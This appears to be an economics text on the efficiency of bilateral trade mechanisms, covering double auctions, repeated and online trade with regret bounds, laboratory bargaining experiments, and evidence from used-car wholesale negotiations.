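A designer could also tolerate profitable lies that people are unlikely to notice. In 2020, Peter Troyan and Thayer Morrill proposed that a lie is obvious only if its best possible result beats honesty's best, or its worst possible result beats honesty's worst. They call a mechanism without obvious lies "not obviously manipulable". This condition is much weaker than requiring honesty to be a dominant strategy, but they proved that no such mechanism for bilateral trade can be efficient, never leave a trader worse off and never run a deficit.

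The best cases cause the problem. Suppose both traders' possible values include 0 and 1, and they trade when their values are equal. A buyer with value 1 who claims 0 might meet a seller with value 0 and get the good for nothing. This lie is obvious unless an honest buyer with value 1 also has some chance of getting the good for nothing, which only a seller with value 0 would accept. Similarly, an honest seller with value 0 must have some chance of receiving 1, which only a buyer with value 1 would pay. When these two traders meet, the buyer must therefore pay 0 and the seller must receive 1.

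Archbold, de Keijzer and Ventre (2022), in *Non-Obvious Manipulability for Single-Parameter Agents and Bilateral Trade*, show that efficient trade needs no subsidy under the half of the definition in which traders compare only worst cases. Under the other half, in which they compare only best cases, efficient trade is impossible if the seller's receipts are capped at any finite multiple of what the buyer pays.

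If traders care only about their worst possible outcome, the mediator can charge the buyer what the buyer reports and pay the seller what the seller reports. Honest traders then gain nothing, but no lie guarantees them a gain, because the trade might still fail. The mediator keeps the difference between the two reports, so there is never a deficit. But a buyer who also considers ordinary cases will understate their value, as buyers who pay their own report did in the first section, and some efficient trades will fail.

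## Many traders and repeated trade

Competition reduces the incentive to lie. A buyer facing the only seller can hope that a low bid will bring the price down, but a buyer with many rivals who bids low is more likely to lose the good to one of them.

### How competition shrinks the deficit

Suppose m sellers each own one unit of the same good and m buyers each want one. Rank the buyers from highest value to lowest and the sellers from lowest to highest, and let k be the last rank at which the buyer values the good at least as much as the seller does. Efficiency then requires k trades.

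Under the pivot rule, each buyer who trades pays the larger of s_k and b_{k+1}, because without that buyer the good would stay with the kth seller or go to the (k+1)th buyer. Each seller who trades receives the smaller of b_k and s_{k+1}. The mediator's loss per trade is the width of the range of prices at which supply equals demand.

If all values are independent and uniform on [0,1], this range is the gap between two neighbouring values out of 2m, which averages 1/(2m + 1). On average there are m/2 efficient trades, so the expected deficit is m/(2(2m + 1)). The expected gains from trade are m times as large, so the expected deficit equals them when there is one pair of traders and falls to a twelfth of them when there are twelve pairs.

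The deficit in this example never quite reaches zero. As with two traders, a buyer with value 0 and a seller with value 1 gain nothing from trade, so the mediator cannot charge any fees, and no other efficient and voluntary mechanism raises more money. Fully efficient trade therefore requires a subsidy for any finite number of traders whose values all come from the same interval.

When buyers' and sellers' values have different ranges, a few extra traders on one side can make efficiency possible. Take one seller with a value uniform on [0,1] and several buyers with values uniform on [0.5,1.5]. After charging the largest fees the traders will accept, the mediator has a deficit of 0.271 with one buyer and 0.094 with two, but a surplus of 0.027 with three. Competition between the buyers raises what even the most reluctant seller expects to earn, so the mediator can charge the seller a larger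 fee.

### Dropping one trade

McAfee (1992), in *A dominant strategy double auction*, avoids the deficit by giving up at most one trade. Suppose four buyers and four sellers have these values, in dollars:

| Rank | Buyer's value | Seller's value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 10 |
| 2 | 80 | 20 |
| 3 | 70 | 40 |
| 4 | 30 | 120 |

The first three pairs should trade, for a total gain of 170. Under the pivot rule, each buyer would pay 40 and each seller would receive 70, so the mediator would lose 90.

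McAfee's auction first tries a single price for everyone, the average of the fourth pair's values, which is 75. All of the first three pairs would accept a price between 40 and 70. Because 75 is outside this range, the auction drops the third pair and uses their values as prices. The first two buyers pay 70 each, the first two sellers receive 40 each, and the mediator keeps the remaining 60. There is no deficit because the third buyer values the good more than the third seller does. If the fourth seller's value were 80 instead of 120, the trial price would be 55, and all three pairs would trade at that price with a balanced budget.

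Honesty is a dominant strategy because nobody who trades can influence the price they face. The buyer with value 80 pays 70 if they report any value above 70, and doesn't get the good if they report less. The buyer with value 70 could get the good only by reporting at least 75, and would then pay 75.

The dropped trade is the least valuable of the k efficient trades, so the auction always achieves at least 1 − 1/k of the first-best gains. With one buyer and one seller, it drops the only possible trade.

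That guarantee counts the mediator's 60 as part of the gains. The traders get only 80 of the possible 170, and *SBBA* (Segal-Halevi, Hassidim and Aumann, 2016) gives an example in which the mediator gets almost all the gains. The paper's auction sets one price for everyone, the smaller of s_{k+1} and b_k. If that is s_{k+1}, all k pairs trade. In the table it is b_3 = 70, so the third buyer drops out, and a lottery excludes one of the three cheapest sellers. The traders then expect to gain about 123 in total, and nobody else receives any money. The lottery is necessary because if the auction picked the two cheapest sellers, the third could get in by understating their value. The guarantee of 1 − 1/k still holds, but only on average over the lottery.

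### How fast markets become efficient

Gresik and Satterthwaite (1989) prove in *The Rate at Which a Simple Market Converges to Efficiency* that, with many traders, the share of the first-best gains lost in the second best falls at least as fast as (ln m)/m², up to a constant factor. The last two columns below give their figures for uniformly distributed values.

| Pairs of traders | Pivot deficit, as a share of gains | Gains lost under the second best | Gains lost at a fixed price of 1/2 |
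|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 15.6% | 25.0% |
| 2 | 50% | 5.6% | 21.9% |
| 4 | 25% | 1.5% | 18.3% |
| 6 | 17% | 0.7% | 16.1% |
| 12 | 8% | 0.2% | 12.6% |

The fixed price improves slowly because the number of willing buyers rarely matches the number of willing sellers. A random draw then determines who cannot trade, and it is as likely to exclude a buyer with value 0.95 as one with value 0.55.

The rules of the second-best mechanism depend on the distributions of traders' values, and Gresik and Satterthwaite point out that no real market changes its rules when those distributions change. A double auction can use the same rules for any distributions, because it just collects bids and offers and picks a price at which supply equals demand.

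The auction in Satterthwaite and Williams (1989), *The Rate of Convergence to Efficiency in the Buyer's Bid Double Auction*, picks the highest such price. Sellers cannot affect the price at which they sell, so they report honestly, but buyers bid less than their values. Lowering a bid by a cent saves the buyer a cent if that bid sets the price, but the buyer loses the good if the bid drops below one of the m sellers' offers. Relative to the chance of saving a cent, this risk grows in proportion to m, so buyers bid below their values by an amount of order 1/m at most. With one buyer, one seller and uniform values, the buyer bids half of what the good is worth to them.

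When the auction may choose any market-clearing price, both sides misreport. Rustichini, Satterthwaite and Williams (1994), in *Convergence to Efficiency in a Simple Market with Incomplete Information*, prove that the misreports are still only of order 1/m and that the resulting inefficiency is of order 1/m². The inefficiency is smaller than the misreports because small misreports block only trades between people whose values are close together. Such trades are a small share of the total, and each is worth little.

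An earlier abstract of *Convergence to Efficiency in a Simple Market with Incomplete Information* gives slower rates for two alternatives, with inefficiency of order 1/m when buyers and sellers face separate prices and 1/√m at a fixed price. *The Optimality of a Simple Market Mechanism* (Satterthwaite and Williams, 2002) shows that no mechanism that meets the usual Bayesian conditions converges faster than the double auction in the least favourable environments.

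Competition also removes most of the bad equilibria that made split-the-difference bargaining unpredictable. In the step equilibria, buyers with many different values all made the same bid. With two or more buyers, such bids can tie, and a buyer who bids slightly more is certain to win instead of facing a lottery. One bad equilibrium survives, in which every buyer bids 0, every seller asks 1 and nobody trades, but a busy market seems unlikely to stay there.

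### Groups that trade together or not at all

Having many traders helps much less when nobody can trade separately. *Non-Excludable Bilateral Trade Between Groups* (Xu, Zhang and Conitzer, 2023) gives the example of an amateur soccer club that wants to buy the right to use another club's field. All members of the buying club would get the field and pay the same increase in fees, and all members of the selling club would lose it and get the same reduction. Members can't compete with one another, because none of them can take another's place in the deal.

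Xu and colleagues find that the outcome depends on which side values the field more on average. If the buyers do, a simple mechanism comes arbitrarily close to full efficiency as the clubs grow. This is a modest result, because in two large clubs the buyers' total value almost certainly exceeds the sellers', so the mediator has little left to find out. If the sellers value the field at least as much on average, deterministic mechanisms generally fall short of full efficiency by a fixed fraction, however large the clubs are, although the possible gain per member shrinks towards zero as the clubs grow.

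If a mechanism must have dominant strategies, balance its budget exactly and use no randomness, it has to be a vote on a price fixed in advance. Members can say whether they favour the deal at that price, but not how strongly, because they would exaggerate if intensity affected the outcome.

The positive result also requires only that each club gain as a whole, so individual members may lose. When everyone affected must consent, as in Mailath and Postlewaite's public-goods result, agreement becomes harder as the number of people grows.

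### When the same two traders meet again

Repetition can help even a single buyer and a single seller, because a trader who walks away today also gives up future gains. Suppose a supplier and a manufacturer could trade every month. Their values are uniform on [0,1] and independent across traders and months. Each learns their own value before deciding whether to take part, and a refusal ends the relationship.

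They can use the expected-externality mechanism with an equal split, which balances the budget exactly every month. The worst-off types expect to lose 1/12 this month, but each trader expects to gain 1/12 in every later month. If a dollar next month is worth δ dollars today, those later gains are worth

(1/12) · δ/(1 − δ)

today. This covers the loss of 1/12 whenever δ is at least 1/2, so moderately patient traders can make every efficient trade without a subsidy. Below 1/2 no mechanism can achieve this, because the two worst-off types' losses add up to at least 1/6 and the future is worth less than that to the pair.

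The calculation relies on values that change. A buyer with value 0 accepts a loss this month because the good may be worth 0.9 to them next month. If values never changed, this buyer would expect no later gain, and the traders would face the one-shot problem every month. *Efficiency with(out) intermediation in repeated bilateral trade* characterizes which combinations of patience and persistence allow efficient trade, and confirms that it fails when traders are very impatient or values are very persistent. It also cites Kiho Yoon's result that sufficiently patient traders can trade efficiently if every value can eventually lead to every other and the budget has to balance only in expectation at the start.

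Susan Athey and Ilya Segal extended the expected-externality mechanism to values that evolve over time. Their version balances the budget in every period, but it may need traders to commit to staying. If traders are free to leave, they have to be patient enough to stay voluntarily.

If traders might discover each other's current values, honesty has to be optimal whatever the other trader reports, and balancing the budget exactly in every period becomes a problem. Pivot payments with a fee of 1/12 from each trader meet this honesty condition but balance the budget only on average, so fees from months without trade have to cover the deficits in months with valuable trades. Athey and David Miller showed that a budget account of limited size can make trade approximately efficient in this way when values are drawn afresh each period.

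Andrzej Skrzypacz and Juuso Toikka let traders' values persist over time and found a necessary and sufficient condition for efficiency when the budget balances in expectation at the outset. But after an unlucky run of values, the intermediary may expect to lose money by continuing. *Efficiency with(out) intermediation* therefore requires that, after any history, the intermediary expect its present and future receipts to cover its payments. If any scheme can meet this condition, a simple one does. Each trader pays a fee that depends only on last period's values, and the intermediary then runs the pivot mechanism.

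If the traders see each other's past reports but not each other's current values, they can do as well with payments that balance exactly in every period as they can with this intermediary. If they might also learn each other's current values, the intermediary can secure efficient trade in cases where exactly balanced payments cannot.

### A platform that has to learn

An online platform, by contrast, meets a new buyer and a new seller in every round, so the traders have no future trades at stake, but the platform can carry money from one round to the next. It starts without knowing the distributions of the traders' values. In each round it offers the seller a price p and the buyer a price q, and sees only whether they accept.

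Computer scientists measure such a platform by its regret after T rounds, which is the gains from trade at the best single price in hindsight minus the gains the platform achieved. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average loss per round goes to zero. This benchmark is modest, since even the best single price usually misses some efficient trades.

*Tight Regret Bounds for Fixed-Price Bilateral Trade* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2025) completes a table of the best possible growth rates of regret, ignoring logarithmic factors. "Adversarial" values can follow any sequence fixed in advance.

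| What the platform sees | Values | Budget balances every round | Budget balances over all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both values | Independent or correlated | T^(1/2) | T^(1/2) |
| Both values | Adversarial | T | T^(1/2) |
| Only acceptances | Independent | T | T^(2/3) |
| Only acceptances | Correlated or adversarial | T | T^(3/4) |

An example shows why balancing the budget in every round sacrifices so much of the gains from trade. Suppose the good is worth 0 or x to the seller and x or 1 to the buyer, all with equal probability, where x is an unknown number close to 1/2. A price of exactly x achieves the full gains, which average 1/2 per round. Any other price excludes either the sellers or the buyers with value x, and achieves only about 3/8. The platform can narrow down x but will almost never hit it exactly, so it keeps forgoing gains of about 1/8 per round. If it may run a small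 deficit, it can pay the seller slightly more than x and charge the buyer slightly less. Everyone then trades, and the subsidy shrinks as the estimate of x improves.

The platform has to earn this money first. In Chen and colleagues' two-phase method, the platform first sets prices to make a profit, then spends it on subsidised trades, from which it also learns about traders' values. *Feature-Based Online Bilateral Trade* (2024) applies the same idea when the platform can observe features of each sale, and shows that the first phase need not give up too many gains from trade. Over a million rounds, T^(2/3) is 10,000 and T^(3/4) is about 32,000, or 1 and about 3 percent of the rounds. The actual losses also depend on constants that these rates omit.

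An outside subsidy lowers regret somewhat. Lunghi, Castiglioni and Marchesi (2025), in *Better Regret Rates in Bilateral Trade via Sublinear Budget Violation*, prove that if the platform may overspend by T^β, with β between 3/4 and 6/7, the best possible regret is about T^(1 − β/3). At β = 6/7 this is T^(5/7), and a larger subsidy does not reduce it further. By the same rough arithmetic, a subsidy of about 139,000 over a million rounds would lower regret from 32,000 to 19,000. The traders receive the subsidy, but it is a lot of money to raise for that reduction.

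Ma, Song and Tong (2026), in *Optimal Online Learning in Bilateral Trade Through Interest*, show that a platform can reach T^(5/7) without outside money if its profits earn enough interest. With adversarial values, the platform earns a tiny sum early, lets it compound, and spends the proceeds on subsidies. The lowest interest rate that achieves this would multiply savings almost sevenfold over a million rounds. A lower rate is enough if each pair of values comes from the same distribution, because prices that were profitable once stay profitable on average. Even so, a platform that arranged a million sales in a month would need an unrealistically high return on its savings.

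A broker who wants to maximize profit instead of gains from trade faces a harder benchmark, because the most profitable mechanism is usually more complicated than a pair of fixed prices. In *Nearly Tight Regret Bounds for Profit Maximization in Bilateral Trade*, Di Gregorio, Dütting and colleagues (2025) let the broker ask traders for their values and require honesty to be a dominant strategy. If the pairs of values come from one unknown distribution, the broker can keep regret against the best such mechanism growing only like √T. If an adversary chooses the values, no algorithm can guarantee any fixed share above two thirds of that mechanism's profit, however long it runs.

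## What experiments and market data show

In a laboratory, researchers assign each trader a value, so they know which trades would have been worthwhile and how much the traders lost by missing them. In a real market, researchers have to infer the values from people's bids and the offers they accept.

### Sealed bids without conversation

When both values are uniform on [0,1], no equilibrium of the split-the-difference auction achieves more than 84 percent of the first-best gains, and some achieve almost none. *The Sealed Bid Mechanism*, by Roy Radner and Andrew Schotter, reports eight experiments in which subjects on the whole captured a large portion of the gains. Their bids resembled the linear equilibrium rather than the inefficient step equilibria.

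*Strategic Play and Adaptive Learning in the Sealed-Bid Bargaining Mechanism* (1998) reports similar results for individual traders. In two experiments, each subject bargained for 50 rounds, and a piecewise linear equilibrium fit their bids and asks well. Traders who bid this way are good at understating their values as buyers and overstating their costs as sellers, so they also lose the trades that the theory predicts they will lose.

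### What talking changes

Valley, Thompson and colleagues (2002), in *How Communication Improves Efficiency in Bargaining Games*, find that letting traders communicate before they bid raises efficiency above the equilibrium level, especially when they talk face to face. They attribute this to "dyadic" strategies, in which the two traders agree on a price that reflects both their values and then both bid it. McGinn, Thompson and Bazerman, in *Dyadic processes of disclosure and reciprocity in bargaining*, study how this happens by comparing pairs who talk face to face, exchange written messages or cannot communicate.

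For example, a seller with value 0.5 and a buyer with value 0.7 fail to trade in the linear equilibrium. If they first tell each other their values, both can submit a price of 0.6 and trade.

This does not contradict the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem. The revelation principle covers a conversation followed by sealed bids, as it does other bargaining procedures, so traders who cared only about money and correctly predicted each other's behaviour could not beat the second best by talking. In the example, a buyer who convincingly claimed a value of 0.55 would pay 0.525 instead of 0.6. Pairs who beat the limit must be passing up some profitable lies, perhaps because they dislike lying to someone's face or care what the other person earns. The experiments are evidence against the assumption that people always exploit their private information.

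However, having a few honest traders may not help. In *(In)efficiency in private value bargaining with naive players*, Possajennikov and Saran study a double auction in which each trader has two possible values. For some parameters the auction has a fully efficient equilibrium, but they show that it has none if some traders naively bid their true values. Talking may help partly by making both traders honest.

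### Predicting disagreement

Most real bargaining has no fixed order of offers. Camerer, Nave and Smith (2019), in *Dynamic Unstructured Bargaining with Private Information*, use the revelation principle to derive predictions without one. In their game, two players divide a sum of money, the "pie", but only one knows its size. There is always something to share, so any failure to agree wastes money.

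The informed player is tempted to claim that the pie is small. Suppose a pie of size π_k leads to a deal with probability γ_k and gives the uninformed player x_k on average. Honesty is optimal for the informed player if

γ_k·π_k − x_k ≥ γ_j·π_k − x_j

for every other size π_j. Combining this condition for two sizes, as in the proof of the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, shows that deals must be at least as likely for larger pies as for smaller ones. Disagreement over small pies is what deters the informed player from pretending that a large pie is small.

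In the experiment, the pie was equally likely to be any whole number of dollars from 1 to 6. To get exact predictions, Camerer and colleagues assumed that players favour equal splits, which gave two candidate equilibria. The efficient one always produces a deal when the pie is at least $4, but the uninformed player then gets only $2, however large the pie is. The other splits every pie equally but leads to more disagreements.

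In the efficient equilibrium, an informed player who honestly reports a $4 pie keeps $2. One who claims the pie is $3 hands over $1.50 and keeps $2.50, but gets a deal only 80 percent of the time, so this player also averages $2.

The experiment had 110 subjects at Caltech and UCLA, who each played 120 rounds with randomly chosen partners. They bargained by moving markers along a scale and had ten seconds to agree.

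| Pie | Deal rate, efficient equilibrium | Deal rate, equal-split equilibrium | Observed deal rate | Uninformed player's average payoff in a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 40% | 29% | 42% | $0.63 |
| $2 | 60% | 43% | 48% | $1.05 |
| $3 | 80% | 57% | 54% | $1.44 |
| $4 | 100% | 71% | 69% | $1.77 |
| $5 | 100% | 86% | 73% | $1.93 |
| $6 | 100% | 100% | 81% | $2.13 |

As predicted, deals become more common as the amount to share grows. But the deal rate rises by only 8 to 9.5 percentage points per dollar, compared with 14 in one equilibrium and 20 in the other, and statistical tests reject both equilibria. Even with $6 to share, about a fifth of the pairs failed to agree. The observed deal rates imply that subjects obtained about 68 percent of the available money, compared with 90 percent in the efficient equilibrium.

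The averages also suggest that the honesty condition failed for small pies. An informed player with a $3 pie earned about $0.84 per round, counting disagreements, but would have earned about $1.00 by bargaining exactly like a player with a $1 pie. So subjects passed up some profitable bluffs, as they did in the experiments with conversation, but here they did worse than the best equilibrium. They had only ten seconds to bargain by moving a marker, which left little chance to build trust or explain an offer.

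Still, the focal points mattered. With pies of $5 and $6, the uninformed player most often got $2, the payoff in the efficient equilibrium (31 percent of deals), and another 19 percent of deals were equal splits. More than half of all deals came in the last two seconds. Camerer and colleagues also trained a statistical model on the early bargaining in each round, such as the players' opening positions. It predicted disagreements about as accurately as the size of the pie did. Using both improved the predictions further, so an equilibrium model based only on the size of the pie leaves out something about how people reach a deal.

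### Do people report honestly when honesty is best?

Pivot payments should make bluffing pointless, because no one can gain by lying. Attiyeh, Franciosi and Isaac (2000), in *Experiments with the Pivot Process for Providing Public Goods*, ran a series of simple tests and found that dishonest reports were much more costly than they had expected, which they could not explain. Mori and Kawagoe (2001) tested the mechanism on a yes-or-no decision about a public project of fixed size. Subjects in both studies reported their true values less than half the time.

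Mori and Kawagoe point out that in any particular situation, some lies do exactly as well as the truth. In the playground example, Ana could report 100 instead of 30 every time and never see a reason to stop. Only the truth is safe to report in every situation, but subjects find this hard to work out from the few situations they experience.

Parco and Murphy (2012), in *Resistance to truthful revelation in bargaining*, report a test with one buyer and one seller. The seller's value is drawn uniformly between 0 and 100, and the buyer's between 0 and 200. If the buyer's bid is at least the seller's ask, they trade at the average of the two, and the experimenter pays each of them a bonus of half the difference. With the bonus, the buyer in effect pays the seller's ask and the seller receives the buyer's bid. These are the pivot payments for a good the seller owns, so honesty is a dominant strategy.

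In an earlier experiment, Parco and Amnon Rapoport found that this bonus led to more deals, though far fewer than the theory predicts. The instructions, which described the price and the bonus separately, may have confused people. Parco and Murphy therefore repeated the experiment with clearer instructions, using 40 students and the same values and pairings over 50 rounds. They told buyers that they would earn their own value minus the seller's offer, and sellers that they would earn the buyer's offer minus their own value. Buyers still bid below their values, and sellers still asked for more than theirs.

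Two features of the design may have contributed. The software warned subjects about bids that could lose them money, but not about bids that could lose them a profitable trade. Shading also reduces earnings only slightly. A buyer with value 80 who offers 70 to an honest seller loses only the trades in which the seller's value is between 70 and 80. This lowers the buyer's average earnings from 32 to 31.5, a difference that is hard to notice in 50 rounds.

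Honest bidding would also have brought only a modest benefit in this case. Without the bonus, the linear equilibrium secures average gains of about 52 out of a possible 58. Honest bids would add the remaining 6, but the experimenter would have to pay an average of 58 per pair. A government that subsidised trade this way would get even less for its money if traders kept shading their bids.

The pivot mechanism is also vulnerable to collusion, in which people coordinate false reports. *The pivotal mechanism revisited* (2025) tests this with groups whose two halves sometimes want opposite things. Everyone's preferences were common knowledge, and one half had a simple way to collude, but there was little collusion unless its members could talk. Although conversation can help two people bargain over a good, it can undermine a mechanism that relies on each person reporting alone.

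### How used-car dealers bargain

Students bargaining for a few dollars may behave differently from professionals. In *The Efficiency of Real-World Bargaining*, Larsen (2020) studies about 265,000 attempts to sell used cars at six American wholesale auction houses between 2007 and 2010. About half of the cars came from dealers and the rest from large sellers such as banks and rental companies.

The seller of each car sets a secret reserve price, and dealers then bid in an ascending auction. If the final bid is below the reserve, the highest bidder can bargain with the seller by phone through the auction house. The final bid counts as the first offer, and the seller can accept it, refuse it or make a counteroffer.

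Nobody can observe the traders' values directly, so Larsen infers what is needed about them from the traders' actions. Larsen first adjusts for differences between cars, then makes the inference in three steps.

1. **Buyers' values.** A bidder should stay in the auction until the price reaches their value. The auction therefore ends at the second-highest value, and the distribution of final bids, together with the number of bidders, reveals the distribution of buyers' values.
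2. **Sellers' values.** A seller who accepts an offer of p must value the car at no more than p, and one who walks away must value it at no less. A counteroffer shows neither. The proportion of sellers with values below p, F_S(p), therefore lies between the proportion who accept p and the proportion who do anything other than walk away.
3. **The trade rule.** Sellers with higher values set higher reserves, so the records show which types of buyer and seller end up trading. By the revelation principle, this is enough to compare the actual bargaining with any other mechanism, without knowing the traders' strategies.

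For example, when the final bid is $1,000 below what the car's characteristics would predict, between 56 and 80 percent of sellers value the car at less than the bid. This method needs only weak assumptions about how people bargain, but it gives ranges instead of exact figures.

| Cars sold by dealers | Expected gains per negotiation | Probability of trade |
|---|---|---|
| First best | $2,442–5,045 | 82–87% |
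| Second best | $2,397–5,029 | 70–83% |
| Seller makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer | $2,344–4,999 | 63–80% |
| Actual bargaining | $1,993–3,933 | 65% |

The ranges are wide because the sellers' values are uncertain, but Larsen gets narrower ranges for the differences between rows by using the same possible values in both. The second best falls short of the first best by $9 to $59 per negotiation, and actual bargaining falls short of the second best by another $377 to $1,123. The unavoidable loss from private information, which the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem concerns, is therefore about 1 to 14 percent of the total loss. The rest comes from the bargaining procedure or from how the traders use it.

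In total, dealers lose 17 to 23 percent of the first-best gains. For cars from the large sellers, the loss is 12 to 20 percent. In about half of the failed negotiations, or somewhat more, the buyer valued the car more than the seller did.

Private information reduces the gains from trade so little here because most buyers value the car more than the seller does, often by thousands of dollars. Some trades are lost in the second best, but they are worth little. In the uniform example, the loss is almost 16 percent of the first-best gains, so that example is a poor guide to this market.

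Larsen cannot tell whether the traders are stuck in a bad equilibrium or whether alternating offers are inefficient in any equilibrium. The second best may also be an unfair standard, since it requires a mediator who knows the distributions and traders who understand why honesty is in their interest. But this defence is only partly convincing, because a single take-it-or-leave-it offer from the seller would achieve almost as much as the second best, provided the seller knew how to choose the price. Such an offer would lower the buyers' expected gains from more than $800 to between $474 and $649, which may be why an auction house that needs to attract both buyers and sellers does not impose it.

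The figures also depend on treating each negotiation separately. A buyer who fails to get one car can bid on another next week, and a seller can try again, so the "values" include what each expects from those later chances. A permanent change in the rules would change these expectations, so the gains from reform could be larger or smaller than the estimates. Private information may also contribute to the remaining loss, labeled procedural, because, as Larsen notes, many of the other obstacles might disappear if the traders knew each other's values.

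More direct evidence that the process matters comes from the employees who relay the offers. *Intermediaries in Bargaining* (Larsen, Lu and Zhang, 2021) compares these mediators across tens of thousands of phone negotiations over used cars. High performers are 22 percent more likely to close a deal than low performers. They do this by helping traders agree sooner rather than by pressing those who disagree to keep going.
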